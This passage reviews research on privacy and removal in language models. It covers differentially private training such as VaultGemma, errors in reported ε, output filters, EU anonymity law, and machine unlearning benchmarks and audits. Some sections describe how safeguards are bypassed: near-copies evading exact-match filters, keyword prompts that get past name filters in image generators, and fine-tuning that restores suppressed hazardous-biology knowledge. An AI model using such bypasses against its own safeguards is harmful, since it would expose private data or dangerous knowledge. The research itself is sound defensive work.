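McKenna and colleagues, including Zhang, set out to predict the effects of private training. They trained versions of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, with up to 778 million parameters and 18 levels of noise. For a given amount of computing, the best private model was usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. With 10²² arithmetic operations, for example, the best size was about 100 million parameters with privacy and about 10 billion without. Past a certain point, extra computing hardly helped unless the developer also had more data or accepted a larger ε. They estimated that training a billion-parameter model well might take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

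Google then trained a model of that size, with Zhang as one of the technical leads. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues report in *VaultGemma* (2025) that the model has 1 billion parameters and a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than individual people, which helps to explain the low ε. The 13 trillion tokens of training text make nearly 13 billion sequences, more than the number of people whose data any company has. The training settings imply that the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or 53,000 for each parameter, compared with the usual rule of thumb of 20 for ordinary models.

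The team ran the extraction test on about a million training passages, with 50-token prompts. They found no exact copies and no near-copies, which they defined as differing from the training text by up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model had produced some.

The price was a large loss of ability, as these benchmark scores show:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B (no privacy) | GPT-2 1.5B (no privacy) |
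|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given |
| TriviaQA (factual trivia) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

The team puts VaultGemma about five years behind ordinary models. The comparison with Gemma 3 probably somewhat overstates how much privacy hurts performance, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training recipe. Still, the biggest loss was on trivia, as we would expect from the long-tail theory, since many of the answers are facts that few documents mention.

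Differentially private training also makes longer answers less accurate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measures the share of models' statements that are correct. On science topics, Gemma 3 1B averaged 50.4%, VaultGemma 39.5% and GPT-2 39.1%. On two other sets of topics, VaultGemma scored 8.7 and 4.6 points lower than Gemma 3 but higher than GPT-2 on both.

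A more common approach, which takes less compute, is to train a model normally and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning on sensitive data. This protects the fine-tuning data but not anything the model memorized earlier, so the VaultGemma team warns that calling such a model "private" can be misleading.

### When the stated guarantee is not the real one

The calculation of ε relies on the program picking its batches at random, because an observer who doesn't know which batch contained an example has a harder time detecting its effect. The usual calculation assumes Poisson sampling, in which the program decides at every step, independently for each example, whether to include it. The resulting batches vary in size, which makes them harder for the hardware to process efficiently. Most developers therefore shuffle the data and split it into batches of equal size, but still report the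 ε for Poisson sampling.

In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) showed that the difference can be large. In one setting, with 10,000 steps and σ = 0.5, the reported ε would be below 1.96, while the true value for shuffled batches was above 10.99. The corresponding values of e^ε are about 7 and nearly 60,000. Shuffling gave almost no more privacy than going through the data in a fixed order, for which ε was about 10.997.

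In a batch of fixed size, each example takes a place that another would have filled, so the rest of the data can reveal which batch the example was in. Under Poisson sampling, including one example doesn't affect whether the others are included.

Chua and colleagues, including Zhang, proved this for a dataset they designed to make the leak as bad as possible, so the proof does not show that any released model leaks that much. But differential privacy is meant to hold in the worst case, so a developer who reports an ε of 1.96 is promising a guarantee that the training did not provide. In *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024), the same researchers extended the result to several passes over the data and built a practical way to do Poisson sampling at scale. VaultGemma uses a version of this method that pads or trims each batch to a fixed size, and its calculation of ε accounts for the padding and trimming.

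The fix has spread slowly. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), a separate study of the gap, describes the mismatch as common in state-of-the-art systems. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that many large-scale implementations still use shuffling because it is more efficient.

Even when ε is correct, models with the same ε can reveal very different amounts of their training data. In *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025), Hu, Wu and colleagues, including Zhang, fine-tuned language models on Enron emails and on profiles of invented authors. They varied the batch size, the number of steps and the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step), and adjusted the noise to keep ε the same. Then they asked the models for details from the data, such as the genre an invented author writes in. Among Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters and an ε of 8,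 all of which had learned the task well, some answered correctly more than 80% of the time and others almost never did.

This does not violate the guarantee, since a factor of 3,000 allows both outcomes. The dataset in this example also contained paraphrases of each profile, so a guarantee for one sample protected each author's genre less than an ε of 8 suggests. Hu and colleagues also shuffled their batches while reporting ε for Poisson sampling. They argue that this doesn't affect the comparison because they treated every model alike. That is not quite convincing, because the size of the error in ε depends on the noise level, which differed between models. Some of the variation may come from differences in the true ε.

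Raising the learning rate, the batch size or the number of steps increased leakage, and developers usually make these changes to get more accuracy at a fixed ε. But for the same amount of computing, combining larger batches with fewer steps reduced leakage. Hu and colleagues warn policymakers against using ε as a certificate of safety. If a regulator tests one model with an ε of 4 and finds it safe, another model with an ε of 4, or even 3, could still leak more.

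### Blocking copies in the output

The last opportunity to block copied text is while the model is generating it. In 2022 GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, let users block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built a stricter filter to find out how well such a defense could work at best.

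Before the model adds each token, their filter checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. If so, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another. The model can therefore keep writing, whereas a filter that rejects whole answers might leave the user with nothing.

Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text for every token would be too slow, so the researchers used a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a sequence, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a new sequence, it uses the same functions to find which bits to look up. If any bit is 0, the sequence is certainly not in the store. If all are 1, it probably is. Other sequences may have set those bits by chance, so the filter sometimes blocks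 a harmless phrase, but it never lets a stored sequence through.

For the 800-gigabyte Pile, the filter took up only 1.6 gigabytes and did not noticeably harm the model's performance on other tasks. It was that small because it stored only repeated sequences. A filter covering every ten-token sequence would need 40.5 gigabytes. Like deduplication, the smaller filter offers no guarantee for text that occurs only once.

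The larger filter would still give the "false sense of privacy" in the paper's title, because blocking exact matches leaves near-copies. A reader would recognize these as the same text, and they can disclose the same private facts. The passage is still stored in the model's weights, and the filter only changes the tokens that would complete a match. Ippolito and colleagues call such filters "necessary but not sufficient".

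They also repeated the extraction test counting near-copies, and in the worst case found twice as many memorized passages as with the exact-match rule. They caution that their threshold may count too many passages or too few, and nobody has a definition of a near-copy that works equally well for prose, code and lists of numbers. A stricter filter would catch more copying, but it would also block more text that only happens to be similar.

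### When a model counts as anonymous in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. If a developer's model counts as anonymous, the developer doesn't have to follow the GDPR's rules for the model itself. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, set out a test for whether a model is anonymous in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

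The Board concluded that a trained model is not always anonymous, even though it contains only numbers. Authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract personal data about any person in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that anyone can download may therefore need to be more resistant to attacks than one that only a company's employees can access.

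Of the three defenses, differential privacy provides the best evidence. The EDPB's opinion names it as an example of the privacy-preserving techniques that authorities should look for, and it is the only one with a limit that covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. Output filters help only with queries, and the EDPB notes that such measures may do nothing to stop someone who has the model from extracting data directly. The opinion's open-ended list of relevant measures does not name deduplication. Deduplication reduces the risk for repeated text, but it cannot show that the risk is insignificant for a person whose details occur once.

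Differential privacy does not by itself show that a model passes the opinion's test, because the opinion sets no maximum value of ε. The test also concerns people, while VaultGemma's guarantee covers individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, and one person's address may occur in many of them. A guarantee for each person would fit the test better, but it is hard to provide for web text because nobody knows which pages concern the same person.

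A developer also can't rely on test results alone. The EDPB says that passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks tested, so VaultGemma's clean result is little evidence that it resists membership inference. The EDPB's opinion also mentions reports of code reviews as possible evidence, and such a review could reveal that a developer had shuffled the batches and reported the wrong ε.

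If developers collected data unlawfully but then make the model truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the unlawful collection should not affect the model's later use. If the model still contains personal data, the GDPR continues to apply to it, including people's right to have their data erased.

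## How to tell whether something has been removed from a trained model

The right to erasure, in Article 17 of the GDPR, lets people require a company to delete their personal data, with some exceptions. A company can delete a person's records from a database, but a trained model has no separate records, because every training example has adjusted the same set of weights. The sure way to comply is to delete the data from the training set and retrain from the start, but retraining a large model for every request costs too much.

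Machine unlearning is the attempt to alter a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training set. Retraining from the start without those data gives the same result but takes more computation, so researchers use a retrained model as the standard for judging an unlearned one.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that it is still debated whether Article 17 applies to trained models. They also describe a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search results in Europe, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. The law may therefore sometimes accept hiding information instead of removing it.

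### Six tests for an altered model

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that Zhang helped to build, provides the most useful checklist for unlearning. The team fine-tuned language models with 7 billion parameters on two sets of text, one to remove later and one to keep. In the News test, both sets were BBC articles. In the Books test, the text to remove was the Harry Potter series, and the text to keep came from a fan wiki about it. For comparison, the team also made a retrained model by fine-tuning the same starting model on only the text to keep.

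The benchmark has six criteria. The first three matter to the person who asks for removal, and the others to the developer:

- **No verbatim memorization.** The model continues passages from the removed text, and a score from 0 to 100 measures the overlap with the real continuation.
- **No knowledge memorization.** The model answers questions about the removed text, with the same scoring.
- **No privacy leakage.** Membership inference should work no better than it does on the retrained model.
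- **Utility.** The model should still answer questions about the text it was meant to keep.
- **Scalability.** Performance should hold up as the text to remove grows, here from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens.
- **Sustainability.** Performance should also survive several removal requests in a row, here four.

The eight methods tested use four approaches. Gradient ascent reverses training so that each step makes the unwanted text less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does much the same but limits how far the model drifts from its original state. The team tested three versions of each: alone, with continued training on the text to keep, and with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on that text. The task vector method trains the model further on the unwanted text, measures how the weights change, and subtracts that change from the original weights. The Who's Harry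 Potter method makes a similar subtraction from the model's predicted probabilities.

These are some of the News results:

| Model | Verbatim | Knowledge | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | 0 | 24.4 | 0 |
| NPO, with training on kept text | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
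| NPO, with prediction penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

Gradient ascent and plain NPO removed the articles by damaging the model so badly that it could no longer answer questions about anything. The task vector method kept the model usable but removed almost nothing. The retrained model's scores are well above zero because a model can guess part of an article it has never seen.

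The privacy score shows why suppressing a text too strongly is also a failure. Imagine pairs of articles, one from the removed set and one that was never in the training data. The team's attack measures how unlikely the model considers each article. Let a be the share of pairs in which the removed article looks less likely than the unseen one, and let r be the same share for the retrained model. The leakage score, in percent, is

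(a − r) / r.

For the retrained model, the share was 47%, close to chance. For the original model it was almost zero, so an attacker could identify the training articles by choosing the likelier one of each pair. After NPO with continued training on the kept text, it was about 97%, so the attacker could identify them by choosing the less likely one instead. If the removed text were a patient's record used to train a model for diagnosing one disease, the attack would reveal that the patient probably had the disease.

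The benchmark allows a leakage score of up to 5 in either direction, and none of the eight methods stayed within that limit. Lee and colleagues write that one method avoided severe leakage, presumably meaning gradient ascent on News, which just missed the limit at 5.2 and left a useless model. On Books, no method came closer than 24 points. The benchmark is also a little inconsistent, since its first two criteria reward scores far below the retrained model's, which encourages the over-suppression that the third criterion penalizes.

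Larger removals and repeated requests both reduced utility further. The test may have been easier than the real task, because the models had learned the text in a short round of fine-tuning, not in their main training. These methods date from 2024, but *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) still reports a "critical limitation" in current methods despite their apparent success.

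### Blocking the wording but keeping the facts

A developer who unlearns a news article for privacy reasons wants the model to lose the facts in it. Copyright does not protect facts, so a developer responding to a copyright complaint wants to block the article's wording but keep the facts. Wei, Shi and colleagues, including Zhang, tested eight ways to do this in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot on CNN articles, gave it the opening of each article, and compared its continuation with the original on eight measures of similarity.

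| Method | Win rate against copying | Facts from blocked articles | Conversation quality (of 10) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 19.6% | 40.5 | 4.7 | 1.00 |
| Instruction not to copy | 54.1% | 33.4 | 4.4 | 1.00 |
| Exact-match filter | 24.8% | 36.2 | 4.7 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 | 4.7 | 0.53 |
| Unlearning (preference optimization) | 66.2% | 28.3 | 2.4 | 1.00 |

The win rate is the chance that a method avoids similarity better than another method chosen at random. It ranks the methods but doesn't measure how much copying is left, and both the instruction and the filter still let some long copies through. R-CAD looks up the blocked article and lowers the probability of the words it would suggest. Its factual score is less good than it looks, because it fell to 5.7 when the lookup always found the right article. Unlearning had the best win rate, but the model lost about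 a third of the facts and half of its conversation score.

Unlearning also cannot help when a chatbot copies from a web page it has just retrieved. In that setting, the instruction did better than the filter with the 7-billion-parameter model, but the filter did much better with a 70-billion-parameter one, so a developer can't assume that a defense that works on one model will work on another.

Fictional characters are harder to block than articles because a character can appear in many poses and styles. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024), another paper Zhang co-wrote, tested 50 characters on image and video generators. The image model Playground v2.5 produced about 30 of them when prompted with their names, and 24 when prompted with 60-word descriptions that left the names out. The words "videogame, plumber" were enough to produce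 Nintendo's Mario, so a filter that checks only for names will miss many prompts that generate these characters. The most effective keywords were those that often appeared with the character's name in a large collection of image captions.

Some commercial services have a language model rewrite the user's request into something more generic. On the image generator Playground, this reduced the number of recognizable characters from about 30 to 14. The researchers then added a negative prompt, which steers the image away from listed words, in this case the character's name and ten associated keywords. That left about four, and the pictures still matched the general request, such as one for a cartoon mouse. But the system has to identify the character the user has in mind before it can write the negative prompt, and the researchers assumed it could. GPT-4V, the model that judged the images, was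 also only 82.5% accurate.

All of this leaves the character in the weights. Even retraining might not remove it. Bogen and colleagues show that CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licenses, can still draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse, because the training data include people's own photographs of him.

### Why removal is hard

Removing one person's data can also expose someone else's. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini, Papernot, Zhang and colleagues ran a membership inference attack on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The attack detected 1.5% of the training images when it was set to wrongly flag only 1 in 10,000 images that were not in the training data.

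The researchers then deleted the 5,000 most exposed images and trained new networks on the other 45,000. The attack had detected only 0.1% of those images before, so they expected the same rate again, but it detected 0.6%. Some of the remaining images had become easier to detect, so the deletion made the attack only about two times less successful, instead of 15 times.

The researchers ruled out the smaller dataset, duplicate images and freed-up capacity as explanations. Their evidence suggests that some ordinary examples become unusual once similar examples are removed. If a dataset has two images of white peacocks, each helps the network recognize the other, but if one is removed, the network has to memorize the one that remains. In one case, deleting ten carefully chosen images raised the attack's accuracy on another image from 66% to 81%.

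This happened with full retraining, so an unlearning method that matched the retrained model perfectly would have the same side effect. An attacker could also request the removal of certain records to expose someone else's. *Unlearn and Burn* (2024), another paper Zhang worked on, found that hostile removal requests can also badly damage the model itself.

Removal would be simpler if each memorized example were stored in one identifiable part of the network. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023), a study with Zhang as senior author, found evidence against many researchers' view that image classifiers memorize in their last few layers. The team gave wrong labels to 10% of the training images, then reset one layer of the trained network at a time and retrained that layer on only the correctly labeled images. For most layers, including the last few,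 the network still gave the wrong labels it had memorized, so the other layers must have contained the necessary information.

The researchers then switched off neurons (whole channels, in convolutional layers) one by one until the network changed its answer. This took about 5 neurons on average for a mislabeled image and 16 for a correctly labeled one. Memorization was therefore concentrated in a few neurons, which were scattered across the layers.

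They also found a way to choose in advance where the network memorizes. Their method reserves some neurons during training and activates them only for particular images. On CIFAR-10, switching off all the reserved neurons afterward reduced accuracy on the mislabeled images from 99.3% to 3.1%, while test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on correctly labeled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, and many of the newly misclassified images were unusual or ambiguous. The method might make later removal easier, but the developer has to plan for it before training. The experiment also removed everything the reserved neurons had memorized, rather than a single item such as one person's photograph.

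In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024), Stoehr, Gordon, Zhang and colleagues looked for memorized text in the smallest GPT-Neo model. It was spread over several layers, although one component in a low layer, which responds mainly to rare words, seemed especially involved. They then tried to make the model unlearn memorized paragraphs by changing only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This worked at least as well as changing all the weights and did less damage to other text, whereas changing a random 0.1% failed.

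That is encouraging, but they measured success by whether the model stopped producing exact copies, and exact copying is easy to disrupt. In one example, replacing the word "email" in the prompt shortened the match by 45 tokens out of 50 without changing any weights, so the paragraph was still in the model. There is also no general rule about which layers to alter. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024), a study of 12 language classification tasks, found that the location of memorization depended on the task.

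### Removing dangerous knowledge

Some researchers and policymakers also propose unlearning as a safety measure, for example to make a model forget how to help with biological weapons. Bogen and colleagues argue that this confuses removal, which takes the effect of particular data out of the weights, with suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. A model can contain information it rarely outputs, and it can produce information that was in none of its training documents. For instance, someone who knows high-school chemistry can derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and a model without that knowledge would be of little use. A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt.

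In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start with suppressing it later. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on text without documents about hazardous biology. Their stronger filter discarded any document that contained two or more terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the main training data. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method alters a trained model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing.

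Circuit breaking and filtering both greatly reduced scores on questions about hazardous biology, with little effect on other knowledge. Further fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, while earlier defenses applied after training usually failed within several hundred steps. This is good evidence that circuit breaking had suppressed the knowledge and that filtering had kept most of it out, much as retraining without that text would.

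Models trained on filtered data still answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The tests also used multiple-choice questions to measure factual knowledge, which is very different from measuring whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

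Zhang's findings about text apply directly when the dangerous material is a specific text, such as a laboratory protocol that a model can recite. Extraction tests can find it, but output filters can miss near-copies, as they can with other memorized text. The work on counterfactual memorization also gives a reason to filter whole topics from the training data instead of single documents.

These findings apply to dangerous abilities only by analogy. Stoehr and colleagues stopped a small model from reciting particular paragraphs, which does not show that skill in virology sits in 0.1% of a large model's weights. The onion effect concerns how easily an attacker can detect training examples, so it does not show that removing one dangerous subject makes another more accessible. Over-suppression also matters less here. A patient is harmed if it lets an attacker tell that her record was in the training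 data, but revealing that a model once trained on virology papers harms nobody.

Unlearning is best used as one safeguard among several. It can deal with material that a filter missed without retraining the model from scratch, and O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking made filtered models more resistant to some attacks. Unlearning offers much stronger protection when a company keeps the weights private than when anyone can download them, because people who have the weights can freely retrain the model to bring the knowledge back. Bogen and colleagues don't expect the methods to improve greatly soon, and suggest that regulators ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, not whether the result is perfect.

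### Auditing the result

A regulator who takes that advice still needs a way to check the result. Ribero (2026), in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, a Google Research article that Zhang did not work on, explains that it is too strict to fail an altered model for any statistical difference between its outputs and those of a retrained model. Two models trained from scratch on the same data can differ just because the developer used different batch sizes, so this test can fail models that never had access to the removed data. Ribero also cites recent work showing that adjusting a finished model always leaves some trace of the data.

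The new test, which Ribero developed with Antonin Schrab and Arthur Gretton, uses three sets of outputs to determine whether the altered model is closer to the retrained model or to the original. It correctly passed models retrained without the data. Of the unlearning methods they tried, only random labeling, which trains the model on the unwanted examples with random labels, passed. Fine-tuning, pruning and Selective Synaptic Dampening failed. Ribero warns that these were simplified versions, so the results do not rank the methods for practical use. Nachez, in *Machine unlearning*, points out that the test has not yet been validated on large language models.

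The test is also fairly weak, because a model could be closer to the retrained model than to the original and still allow membership inference against the person who asked for removal. The auditor also needs outputs from a retrained model, and unlearning was meant to avoid retraining. For large models, the test may therefore be more useful for checking a method on a small scale than for checking each request. Any pass would be temporary, because the next round of removals could expose data that had seemed safe (the onion effect).
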